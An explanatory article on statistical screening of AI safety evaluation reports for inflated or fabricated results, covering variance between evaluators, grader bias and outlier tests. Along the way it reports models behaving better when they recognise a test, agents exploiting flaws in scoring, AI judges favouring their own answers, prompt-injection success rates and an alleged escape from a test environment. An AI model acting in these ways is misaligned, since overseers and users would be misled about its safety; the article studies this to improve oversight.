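# Statistical screening for anomalous or inflated AI safety evaluation reports

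## What makes a safety report misleading, and what can a statistical screen do?

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model behaves dangerously or could help someone who wants to do harm. The evaluator gives the model a set of requests or tasks, a grader (a person, a text-matching rule or another AI model) marks each answer, and the evaluator combines the marks into a score. A simple test might contain several hundred requests for help with crimes or weapons, and the score would be the share the model refuses. Companies and research groups publish these scores, but most readers have to take them on trust because repeating a test requires the exact questions, marking rules and model version. Statistical screening partly addresses this problem by comparing each published result with similar results from other evaluators and picking out the unusual ones for a closer look.

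### Who publishes safety results, and who relies on them

A model's developer usually tests it before release and publishes the results in a model card or system card, which is a first-party report. A result that anyone else publishes is a third-party report. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected 186 first-party reports from model releases and 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of which were entirely the work of third parties. Their count covers topics such as bias, privacy and environmental impact but leaves out weapons risks, so it is only a rough guide to safety testing in the narrower sense.

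Some third parties test models continuously. The testing company Gray Swan publishes its own results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which had reports on 78 models and 17 benchmarks (standard test sets) in late 2026. Governments also test models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found problems in unreleased models, which the developers then addressed. Anthropic and OpenAI have been expanding their work with outside evaluators, although *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence.

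Evaluation results affect important decisions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The EU's AI Act uses benchmarks to identify models that pose systemic risk. Buyers and ordinary users also rely on published results, and Reuel and colleagues point out that they mostly do so instead of running their own tests.

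Checking the results is hard even when a developer is fairly open. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two British bodies published their own evaluations. But key passages of the risk report were redacted, and outsiders could not reproduce the results that bore on safety. Developers also have products to sell, and *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for how evaluators should document their work, notes that companies under evaluation, in AI and elsewhere, have strong incentives to game the process and influence what gets reported.

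### Fabrication, selective reporting and inflation

Fabrication means inventing results for tests that nobody ran or altering real results. For example, a developer that promised to test 1,000 harmful requests might run out of time after 400, enter "refused" for the other 600 and publish the total.

Selective reporting means publishing some true results and withholding others because of what they show. For example, a developer might try five jailbreaks (requests worded to get round a model's safeguards) on its model, find that three work, and publish only the two that failed, even though every number in the report would be correct. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this practice among the threats to sound research, giving the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result. It separately lists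 publishing a study but reporting only its favourable outcomes.

A reported result is inflated if it is more favourable than a fair repeat of the test would give, whatever the cause or intent. For example, a grading rule might count any answer containing "I'm sorry" as a refusal, even though the model tends to apologise and then give the instructions anyway. The developer could then honestly report that 4% of harmful requests succeeded, when a careful repeat would find 15%.

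These categories overlap because inflation describes a number, while fabrication and selective reporting describe someone's conduct. A fabricated safety result will usually be inflated. Selective reporting would also inflate a number if the developer ran one test ten times and published the best run, but it doesn't always do so. A fair repeat of the two failed jailbreaks would confirm both results. A statistical screen works only on numbers, so it may detect inflation but cannot tell whether a forger, a lenient grader or a lucky run produced it. It may well miss the three unpublished jailbreaks altogether.

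Much of what inflates results falls between honest error and fraud. Leech and colleagues (2024), in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, catalogue more than forty such practices, including letting test questions leak into a model's training data and giving rival systems a weaker set-up in a comparison. The catalogue mostly concerns scores on public benchmarks, as does a frank admission by Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. He said in an interview that the published results for Meta's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of how companies use benchmarks, treats the episode as a warning sign but concedes that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, perhaps impossible, to prove.

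A lawsuit announced in November 2026 makes related but untested allegations, which concern the conditions of testing rather than the scores. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office alleged that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The office sued after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the Attorney General alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs of escape while assuring the public that its testing was under strict control. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

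### Which direction flatters

Safety tests differ in whether a higher or lower score is better, so reviewers have to know which applies before they can call a result suspiciously good.

| What the evaluator tests | What the score measures | Flattering result |
|---|---|---|
| Response to harmful requests | Share refused | High |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Attack success rate: share of harmful requests answered | Low |
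| Dangerous capability, such as skill at hacking | Share of tasks completed | Low |
| Response to harmless requests that merely look harmful | Share answered | High |
| Conduct of an AI agent doing ordinary tasks | Share of runs in which it cheats | Low |

Sometimes reports differ only in how they present the same result. A developer that reports a 94% refusal rate could instead report a 6% attack success rate, provided the grader marks every answer as either a refusal or a successful attack. Gray Swan prints "lower is better" beside its measures of misuse and cheating, so readers don't have to guess how to read the scores.

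For tests of dangerous capabilities, which scores are flattering depends on the claim being supported as well as on the test. A company wants a high score for finding software flaws when it advertises a model to security professionals, but may want a low one when it argues that the model is safe to release. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, raises the possibility that developers deliberately understate a capability to avoid regulation. A screen designed to flag unusually high capability scores would miss every such case.

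Scores on some safety tests are also negatively correlated. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, gathered answers from 192 models on eight public safety benchmarks. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. The correlations between the models' estimated abilities ran from −0.67 to −0.77, where −1 would be a perfect negative correlation. A model that refuses almost everything can therefore earn an outstanding refusal score without any misreporting. A screen based on that score alone might flag a sound report, even though the model's poor result on harmless requests would explain the score. Averaging everything into one safety score first doesn't solve the problem. A single underlying factor explained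 only 47% of the variance between models in this study, against 77% for three factors, so a fair comparison has to keep different kinds of test separate.

### Models that behave differently under test

A report can also mislead when the people behind it have done nothing wrong. Bengio and colleagues note that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model is more cautious under test than in public use, an evaluator can run the test properly, report it in full and still leave readers with a false impression. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), which deals with models that recognise tests, proposes limits on the safety claims that developers may draw from such results. According to the paper, overstated claims can hurt users, institutions that buy AI systems, regulators and the wider public.

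A model that behaves better when tested misleads a report's readers in much the same way as human misreporting, but the remedy differs. Statistical screening checks the people who produce the reports. Comparing evaluators will not expose a model that behaves better for all of them, because all their results would shift together.

Deception by a model and inflation by a developer can overlap in one case. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues imitated this kind of deception by giving models a hidden instruction that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. A developer could do the same during its own tests and leave the instruction out of the published report. Although the model's behaviour would change, the developer would be responsible for the inflated results, which a screen of reports is meant to detect.

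### Pool, flag, audit, record

Screening begins with pooling comparable results from many evaluators, ideally for the same version of the same model on the same test. The spread of those results is the pooled distribution. In AI safety, even this first step is difficult. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies and observed that organisations differ in their protocols, their graders, the number of attempts they allow an attacker and how they report results. They judged the studies too varied to combine into one meaningful estimate.

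Next, a rule, preferably written down before anyone sees the results, flags any report that lies too far from the others in the flattering direction. A flag is a reason to investigate, not a finding of misconduct. An auditor then conducts an enhanced audit, either examining material missing from the public report or running the test again. For a claim about refusals, Vishwarupe and colleagues say this requires the set of requests, the grading procedure, the scoring rules and an identifier for the exact version of the model. Finally, the auditor records the outcome, even when nothing was wrong, because these records are needed to learn whether the rule is useful.

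The sequence comes from older fields. Clinical trials, in which dozens of hospitals may follow one protocol, use central statistical monitoring, where a central office compares the data from every site and looks for sites whose figures are unusually high, low or tidy. In proficiency testing, an organiser sends the same sample to a group of medical or chemical laboratories and compares their measurements. Health services compare death rates between hospitals, after adjusting for how ill the patients were, and investigate the outliers.

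Laboratory proficiency tests and hospital comparisons differ in how much the participants share. Laboratories in a proficiency test measure the same material, so an outlying result is fairly direct evidence of a problem at that laboratory. Hospitals treat different patients, so an outlier may only reflect incomplete adjustment for those differences. AI safety reports can resemble either case. Ten evaluators running one fixed test on one model version are close to the laboratories. When ten developers test ten models by ten methods, an outlier is even harder to interpret than it is among hospitals.

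### How to judge a screen

Any screen has to allow for luck, which the standard error measures. The standard error is the typical amount the score would change if the evaluator reran the test on a fresh set of similar requests, with everything else unchanged. It is larger for shorter tests, so a startling score from a short test may be due to luck. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many independent requests.

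Three further terms describe how well the flags work. Sensitivity is the share of misleading reports that the screen flags. The false positive rate is the share of sound reports that it flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged reports that are misleading, and it is probably the figure an accused developer would care about most. A stricter rule lowers the false positive rate but usually lowers sensitivity too. Positive predictive value also depends on how common misleading reports are. If nearly all reports are sound, even a low false positive rate can produce more wrong flags than right ones.

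Estimating the screen's sensitivity also requires checking whether reports it did not flag are misleading. Auditing only the flagged reports shows how often a flag is right, but not how many misleading reports the screen missed.

### The nearest published attempts

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have run the whole sequence of pooling, flagging and auditing on AI safety reports. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues probably came closest. They used their pool to work out which test questions are usually easy for models and which are hard, then looked for models with an improbable pattern of answers, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. They set the threshold to flag 10% of 171 genuine models, and they call that figure a policy choice about how many genuine models an auditor would re-examine unnecessarily.

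The method flagged 90% of runs when models had instructions to be cautious on only one category of harm, and 97% when they had instructions to be cautious only when a trigger phrase appeared. It flagged just 35% when the instruction applied to every question, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary model that happens to be strict. Adding a comparison with the model's own earlier results brought detection to between 94% and 97% in all these conditions. These figures are encouraging, but the researchers had planted the deception themselves and questioned the models directly. An outsider who has only a developer's published percentage cannot inspect the pattern of answers.

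*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) examines developers' conduct more directly, though it uses capability scores. It places many models and benchmarks on a common scale and estimates each model's ability twice, once from benchmarks for which leading developers have published results and once from the rest. If models did much better on the publicised benchmarks, that would suggest that developers had tuned their models to those tests or had chosen which scores to show. The paper found no statistically significant evidence of either, so the effect may be absent or too small to detect with these data.

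## Why do honest evaluators get different results for the same model?

Two careful, honest evaluators can test the same model and get attack success rates of 8% and 15%. A screen that flagged every gap of this size would mostly flag honest work, so its designers need to know how much honest results vary and why. The evidence comes from studies that repeat a test many times, comparisons of graders, and a few tests that governments ran together. Much of it comes from tests of capability rather than safety, but both kinds of test rely on prompts, software and graders.

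### Where the differences come from

An evaluator can test only a sample of the harmful questions people might ask a model, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. The choice of which prompts to leave out also affects the score. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a test of scientific work, drew 200 random requests that users had sent to a scientific AI service and kept the 178 that all nine models completed. This compared every model on the same completed requests, but it removed the requests closest to the models' safety limits. An evaluator who kept those requests and counted each refusal as a failure would have run an equally honest test and published different scores.

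Model outputs are also partly random, so the same prompt may produce a refusal the first time and instructions the second. Running each prompt several times and averaging the results reduces this variation but makes the test more expensive.

The form of the question can also change the result. Anthropic published advice on building safety evaluations in November 2026. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company warned that results can depend on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, and on how the evaluator arranges the answer options.

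Test software passes the prompts to the model, gives it any tools it needs and controls when each run stops. It affects results most for agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps. Brueckner and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the software moved agents' results about as much as changing the model. In their own test, 258 of the 1,602 runs stopped early, mostly because the model had run out of room for text. Those runs averaged 2.18 out of 10, compared with 6.73 for the rest. In a test of dangerous capability, software that cuts runs short would therefore make a model look safer than it is. Huo quotes Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, as saying that testing a system or several agents together introduces many more sources of variance than testing a model.

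Evaluators also differ in how hard they try to draw out bad behaviour. If each attempt to get round a model's safeguards has a 5% chance of working, an evaluator who makes one attempt per harmful request will report an attack success rate of about 5%. Another who makes fifteen independent attempts, and counts the request as answered if any of them works, will report about 54%. Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse do weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

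Finally, evaluators may have tested different systems under the same name. A product name can cover several versions of a model, and some evaluators switch off the standard safeguards to measure the model's underlying behaviour, as Ryan notes.

The grader is the remaining source of variation, and researchers have measured it better than most of the others.

### Adding up the variance

Statisticians usually describe spread by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average, or by its square, the variance. Variances are convenient here because those of independent causes add up. For honest evaluators of one model:

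total variance = prompts + random output + wording + software + grader + effort + version

Each term is the variance that one cause would produce alone. The sum also needs a covariance term if the causes are correlated, for example if the teams with the best software also try hardest to break the model.

Prompts and random output produce sampling error, which shrinks as the test grows. If an evaluator uses *n* prompts and runs each one *k* times, the variance from the choice of prompts is proportional to 1/*n*, and the variance from random output is proportional to 1/(*n* × *k*). The other five terms make up the between-evaluator variance, which adding prompts does not reduce. When all the evaluators use the same prompts, the choice of prompts does not contribute to differences between their results, because any peculiarity of the list affects them all.

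As a hypothetical example, suppose that a model answers 10% of harmful requests and that each evaluator tests the same version of it on 400 such requests. Sampling error then has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Suppose also that wording adds a standard deviation of 2 points, software 1, the grader 3 and effort 4. The variances add up to 1.5² + 2² + 1² + 3² + 4² = 32.25, so the total standard deviation is about 5.7 points. Testing 1,600 requests instead of 400 would reduce it only to about 5.5.

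A developer in this example might correctly publish a standard error of 1.5 points. A reader who relied on that figure would mistake an ordinary 6-point gap between two reports for a highly unusual one.

### Running the same test again

Even a single evaluator who repeats a test without changing anything will get a range of results. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports 23 runs of one model, all with the same settings, on LiveMCPBench, a 95-task test of how well AI agents use software tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the scores follow a roughly normal distribution, two evaluators who each ran this test once would get scores more than 10 points apart about one time in five.

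The results varied partly because the model approached the tasks differently from run to run, and partly because of the grader. The grader was an AI model that wrote new marking criteria for every task in every run, so the same work could pass under one set of criteria and fail under another. The study did not measure the two effects separately, which would have required grading the same transcripts repeatedly.

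Chance could account for most of the variation. If each task were the toss of a separate biased coin, an average success rate of 69.4% over 95 tasks would give a standard deviation of at most 4.7 points. The observed standard deviation of 5.4 points is a little higher, perhaps because something, such as a broken tool, affected many tasks at once in certain runs. But with only 23 runs, the difference between 4.7 and 5.4 could also be due to chance.

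For safety testing, the closest equivalent is a study of SimpleAudit, a tool for comparing models when no standard safety test exists. One AI model plays the user and questions the model under test over several turns, and another, the judge, grades the conversation for severity. The tool converts the grades into a score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) ran it ten times for each combination of models on eight Norwegian scenarios, then checked how much the average of fewer runs differed from the ten-run average. For models with their safety training intact, the typical gap fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine.

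The 8.3 is a useful warning about single runs, but the 0.9 is less reassuring than it looks, because the nine runs appear to come from the same ten that make up the reference. Leaving out one of ten runs always moves the average by one ninth of that run's distance from the ten-run average, and one ninth of 8.3 is 0.92. The figure would therefore have come out the same however long the tool took to settle. Nine new, independent runs would typically miss the true long-run average by about 2.9 points.

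Gautam and colleagues also used a larger set of 36 scenarios to compare two sizes of Borealis, a Norwegian language model. The larger version averaged 43.7 and the smaller 42.3. The standard deviations between runs were 5.0 and 4.4 points, so an evaluator who tested each version once would have found the smaller one scoring higher about four times in ten.

### Strict and lenient graders

Repeat runs with a fixed set-up don't capture the differences that arise when evaluators choose different graders. Brueckner and colleagues had three AI models grade all 1,602 runs in K-Bench without telling them which model had produced each run. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave an average of 5.37 out of 10, xAI's Grok 4.5 gave 6.24 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max gave 6.38. The graders differed more on whether a run was fully successful. The strictest accepted 22.2% of runs and the most lenient 48.9%, so an evaluator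 who published only a pass rate could more than double it by changing the grader.

All three judges nevertheless ranked the nine models in nearly the same order (Kendall's *W* = 0.955, where 1 is perfect agreement). Comparisons between models that share a grader are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between scores from different graders. No human graded the runs, so nobody can tell which judge had the right standard.

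Weak graders can also err mainly by being too lenient. Gautam and colleagues compared small judges with GPT-5 on the same conversations. The smallest judge gave a "low" severity rating or a pass to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 had rated critical or high. Two larger judges did so in about 10% of cases, and GPT-5 itself did so in 4% when it graded them again. An evaluator who chose the smallest judge to save money would unintentionally publish inflated safety scores.

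The questioner mattered at least as much as the judge. Gautam and colleagues attributed a share of 0.52 to the model under test, 0.28 to the questioner and 0.25 to the judge. These shares can add up to more than 1 because each compares a factor only with the variation that no factor explains. When the researchers let GPT-5 take both roles, the questioner's share rose to 0.39 and the judge's fell to 0.18. Stronger questioners lowered all the scores, and GPT-5 lowered them so much that the differences between the safer models almost disappeared. Effort can therefore change both how safe the models look and which ones look different from each other.

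Some grading faults affect every evaluator equally. Vaghasiya and colleagues had three experts review 496 graded tasks from four tool-use benchmarks, and the experts disagreed with the official grade on 92 of them. In one travel task, a user cancelled two bookings and asked what the other upcoming flights would cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the marking rule looked for "1628", a total that included cancelled bookings. Every evaluator who ran the benchmark as supplied would have marked the right answer wrong, so comparing their scores would not have exposed the fault. The fault would make scores differ only if one evaluator corrected the rule and others didn't. Vaghasiya and colleagues also offer their own benchmark, so they have some interest in finding faults in others.

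### Tests that governments ran together

The most direct way to measure differences between evaluators is to have several of them test the same model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies, began doing this in November 2024. According to a summary by Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, the pilot used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and three public tests of mathematics, reading comprehension and multilingual knowledge. The evaluators had two software packages, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. The network's first finding was that "small methodological differences can have a large impact". This is notable because mathematics questions have definite answers, so one would expect evaluators to disagree less about them than about whether a reply about explosives is harmful.

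The next exercise, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025), set out to compare AI graders with human ones and to see how results changed with the language of the test. According to Korea AISI, it covered ten languages and two models (Mistral Large and Gemma 2), and its tests included harmful requests and hacking. Korea AISI concludes that grading is inherently subjective, translation is imperfect and automatic grading has limits.

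In July 2025 the network published a third exercise, on agents. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a pass rate of about 40% in English, slightly better than in other languages overall, though not for every model or risk. The best pass rates for any combination of model and risk were around 60–70%, compared with about 99% in the earlier exercise on conversations. The UK AISI cautions that the two exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data.

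These exercises support the view that method matters a great deal, but they are less useful for setting a screen's threshold. That requires a figure for how much evaluators differ on the same model and test. Differences between languages are a poor substitute because they mix the model's real weaknesses with the quality of the translation and the graders' habits.

With better documentation, readers could at least explain more of the variation. Anthropic's advice covers several of the sources of variation described above. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* dates it to 13 November 2026. Ryan reports that Anthropic asks evaluators to check AI graders against human experts, publish the statistical uncertainty and record the test settings so that others can reproduce the result. Anthropic also recommends testing long conversations,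 because a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth.

Other parts of the advice concern whether a test measures the right thing. Anthropic wants evaluators to measure both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones, because a model that refuses every question about suicide fails to direct anyone to help. Three years earlier, Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) also described how hard it is to build reliable tests. The newer advice would help outsiders compare reports if developers, including Anthropic, followed it, but two evaluators could follow all of it and still choose different graders and different amounts of effort.

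### Models really do differ

Differences between models can be far larger than any of these differences between evaluators. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, released on 1 December 2026, puts many models through the same tests. One test measures how often an agent exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In 25 scenarios, the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%.

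A rate of 0.8% is less than one scenario in 25, so Gray Swan must have averaged repeated runs or given partial marks. With so few scenarios, the sampling error for a model near the middle of the range could reach 10 points. Chance might well explain the gap between 0.8% and 4.1%, but not a gap of 62 points.

The ranking also changes with the test. The tracker measures resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best result, and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the worst. Google therefore had the best result on this test and the worst on another, with different models. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan has developed 12 new tests with Nvidia but says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

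An unusually safe score is therefore not suspicious in itself. If OpenAI published a gaming rate of 1% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the figure would look extreme beside those for all other models, but it would agree with Gray Swan's figure for the same model. Conversely, a developer could publish a rate of 20% for a model that Gray Swan had measured at 62.8%, and the figure would look normal to anyone who checked only the overall range. To catch that discrepancy, a screen has to compare the published rate with other evaluators' results for the same model.

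### Separating a lenient evaluator from a safer model

Suppose that several evaluators have each tested several models. A simple way to analyse their scores is to divide each one into four parts:

score = overall mean + model effect + evaluator effect + remainder

The model effect is how far a model sits above or below the average for all models. The evaluator effect is the same measure for an evaluator, so it includes any consistent leniency in grading. The remainder includes sampling error and any special treatment an evaluator gives a particular model.

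In this invented example, evaluators A, B and C have measured attack success rates for models X, Y and Z, and C developed Z. A lower rate is safer.

| Evaluator | X | Y | Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| B | 14% | 24% | 34% | 24% |
| C (developer of Z) | 12% | 22% | 14% | 16% |
| Average | 12% | 22% | 26% | 20% |

The overall mean is 20. Z averages 26, so its model effect is +6. C averages 16, so its evaluator effect is −4. The expected score for C on Z is 20 + 6 − 4 = 22. C reported 14, so the remainder is −8.

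That calculation understates the gap because C's score for Z helped set the expectation. The 14 lowers C's average, which makes C look generally lenient even though its results for X and Y are exactly midway between A's and B's. It also lowers Z's average, which makes Z look safer. If the analyst leaves out the 14 and fits the other eight scores, the expected score for C on Z is 32, midway between 30 and 34, and the gap becomes 14 − 32 = −18.

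In a complete table with *R* evaluators and *M* models, the ordinary remainder for a score is always (1 − 1/*R*) × (1 − 1/*M*) times the gap that the analyst finds by leaving that score out. With three evaluators and three models, the fraction is 4/9, so a gap of −18 appears as a remainder of −8. With ten of each, the fraction is 81%. The ordinary remainder therefore leaves out much of an unusual result when the table is small, as tables in AI safety are likely to be.

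Brueckner and colleagues arrived at an equivalent formula for a judge that grades its own work as well as other models':

self-preference = (own score for itself − own average for others) − (peers' average for it − peers' average for others)

For C, this gives (14 − 17) − (32 − 17) = −3 − 15 = −18. The two methods agree whenever every evaluator has tested every model. In K-Bench a high score is good, so a judge that favours itself gets a positive result. For attack success rates the sign is reversed because a low rate is good, so −18 means that C reported a rate for its own model 18 points lower than expected from its other results.

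### Graders that mark their own work

Two of the three judges in K-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, were among the nine models tested. Brueckner and colleagues found a self-preference of +0.83 points out of 10 for Sol and +0.11 for Grok.

This doesn't show in Sol's raw marks. Sol gave itself an average of 7.90, slightly below the 8.01 and 8.20 it received from the other judges. But the published averages imply that it marked the other eight models about 1.0 point lower than the other judges did, and itself only about 0.2 lower. The difference was large enough to affect the result. Sol finished first in the combined table, 0.42 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, although both of the other judges had put Opus 5 first.

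The formula does not show why Sol favoured itself. The researchers removed the models' names from the work, but Sol may have recognised its own style, or may apply the same standards when it grades as when it writes. Sol also ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, second of nine, while the other judges ranked Luna fourth. Brueckner and colleagues could not tell whether this was favouritism towards a related model or an honest disagreement about quality. Each model attempted each task only once, and the study concerns scientific work, so the sizes of these differences may not carry over to safety tests.

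Still, the tendency is probably not limited to one model. Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, had eleven models answer questions about images, then had each model grade everyone's answers. After the researchers adjusted for each model's ability and each grader's leniency, every model favoured its own answers, by 2.6 points on average and by 12.9 points for the smallest model. A majority vote among all eleven graders agreed with human graders on 96.0% of 400 sampled conversations, compared with 92.5% for the best single grader.

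A developer that uses its own model to grade its own safety tests might therefore publish inflated results in complete good faith.

### When the decomposition misleads

The four-part formula assumes that an evaluator shifts every model's score by the same number of points, which may not be true of real evaluators. Suppose that A and B are still right on average, but C's grader overlooks one in five successful attacks on every model. True rates of 12%, 22% and 32% would become 9.6%, 17.6% and 25.6%. The self-preference formula would then give −3, even though C had treated all three models alike. C would appear to favour Z only because Z had the most successful attacks to overlook.

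Taking logarithms of the rates before fitting solves this problem, because it turns a constant proportion into a constant difference. In the original example, it raises the expected score for C on Z only from 32% to about 32.2%, so the scale does not explain the gap. Logarithms would not help with a questioner like GPT-5 in SimpleAudit, which drove the safer models towards the same low score.

Sampling error also builds up in the comparison. The −18 combines nine scores, and if all nine are equally noisy, its standard deviation is 1.5 times that of a single score. If each score varied as much as single runs of LiveMCPBench did, the standard deviation would be about 8 points, and −18 would be a little more than two standard deviations from zero. Whether that justifies a flag depends on the screen's rule and on how many reports it covers.

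Even a large and reliable gap shows only that C's result for Z is inconsistent with the others. A and B might both have tested an older version of Z, or left out safeguards that ordinary users get, in which case C's 14% could be the fairest figure in the table. The comparison also depends on C having tested X and Y. If C had published only its 14% for Z, no calculation could show whether C is lenient with every model or only with its own, and it is uncommon for developers and outsiders to test even one model in the same way.

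## How is one report compared with the pool?

When several evaluators have tested the same model in the same way, a single subtraction shows how far one report is from the rest. Deciding whether that difference is unusual is harder, because it depends on how much honest results normally vary. The methods below differ mainly in where they get their estimate of this variation. Most come from laboratories, hospitals and clinical trials.

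The example used throughout is invented. Eight evaluators put the same 500 harmful requests to one version of a model and count the successful attacks. The seven outside evaluators count 30, 36, 27, 40, 33, 37 and 29. The developer counts 5, so it publishes an attack success rate of 1.0%. The outside evaluators' rates range from 5.4% to 8.0% and average 6.63%.

### Distance in standard deviations

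The simplest measure is the z-score, which expresses the distance in standard deviations:

z = (reported rate − average of the others) / standard deviation

If honest evaluators differ only by chance, the standard deviation is the sampling error of a rate *p* measured on *n* requests, which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 6.63% and *n* = 500, this is 1.11 percentage points, so the developer's z is (1.00 − 6.63)/1.11, or about −5.1. In a normal distribution, z falls below −3 about once in 740 tries and below −5 about once in 3.5 million.

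This calculation treats the average of the other seven evaluators as exact. Allowing for sampling error in that average multiplies the standard deviation by √(1 + 1/7) and brings z to −4.7. The formula also assumes that each evaluator drew a fresh set of requests. Because all eight used the same list, the formula probably overstates the sampling error, and the true z would be further from zero.

Luck is a poor explanation for the developer's score. But honest evaluators also differ in their graders, software and effort, and this z-score doesn't account for those differences.

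### Adding the variance between evaluators

The next method allows for those differences by adding the between-evaluator variance to the sampling variance:

z = (reported rate − average of the others) / √(*s*² + τ²)

Here *s* is the sampling error and τ (tau) is the standard deviation between honest evaluators. If τ is 2 points, the total standard deviation is √(1.11² + 2²) = 2.29 points and z is about −2.5. An honest evaluator would get a result that low about once in 140 tries. The report is still unusual, but a rule that flags reports at z = −3 or below would not flag this one.

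The conclusion now depends heavily on the assumption that τ is 2 points, which the rates from the seven outside evaluators don't support. Those rates have a standard deviation of 0.95 points, slightly less than sampling error alone should produce, so the usual estimate of τ from them is zero. If τ were 2, seven evaluators would agree this closely only about 2% of the time.

That isn't conclusive either, because the seven results may agree because they came from the same grader and software. A developer using a different but equally reasonable grader could then get a result well outside their range. Seven results are also too few to estimate the spread well. In 95% of such samples, the standard deviation would be between 45% and 155% of its true value.

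Estimating τ from all eight reports is a mistake. The estimate is 1.9 points, all of it due to the developer's own report. An extreme result would then increase the variance used to judge it, making it appear less unusual.

### Why a small pool cannot flag its own outlier

The same problem affects the most obvious method, which is to flag any report more than three standard deviations from the mean, with both figures calculated from all eight reports. The mean is 5.93%, the standard deviation is 2.18 points, and the developer's z is about −2.3. If the developer had reported no successful attacks, z would still have been −2.3 to one decimal place, because the more extreme score would also have increased the standard deviation.

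In fact, no score could reach −3. The most extreme case is when *n* − 1 evaluators all report the same rate and the last reports a rate *d* points lower. The mean then falls by *d*/*n*, which leaves the last report *d*(*n* − 1)/*n* below it. The standard deviation, calculated in the usual way with *n* − 1 as the divisor, is *d*/√*n*. Dividing one by the other removes *d* altogether:

largest possible z = (*n* − 1)/√*n*

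Any disagreement among the other evaluators makes z smaller. The largest possible z is 2.47 for eight reports and 2.85 for ten, so a three-standard-deviation rule can never flag a report in a pool of ten or fewer. With eleven reports the limit rises to 3.02, and a flag becomes possible. A two-standard-deviation rule cannot flag any report in a pool of five or fewer.

ISO (2015), the international standard on the statistics of proficiency testing, notes that a scheme with few participants may produce no action signals, its term for the most serious kind of flag. One response is to keep the calculation and lower the threshold. Grubbs' test, a standard test for a single outlier, has a 5% limit of 2.13 for eight reports, and the developer's result exceeds it.

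Grubbs' test works less well when there are two outliers. If the evaluator who counted 27 had also counted 5, both reports of 5 would have a z of only −1.6, because each would pull the mean toward itself and increase the standard deviation.

### Ways round the limit

The simplest remedy is to leave the report out and compare it with the mean and standard deviation of the others. The seven outside rates have a standard deviation of 0.95 points, or 1.01 after allowing for the uncertainty of their average, which gives the developer a score of −5.6. Because seven reports give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, the reviewer should look this score up in the *t*-distribution instead of the normal distribution. A score this low would occur by chance about once in 1,400 tries. But leaving out one report doesn't help much if another is also misleading. If the pool included the second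 count of 5, the developer's score would shrink to −2.0.

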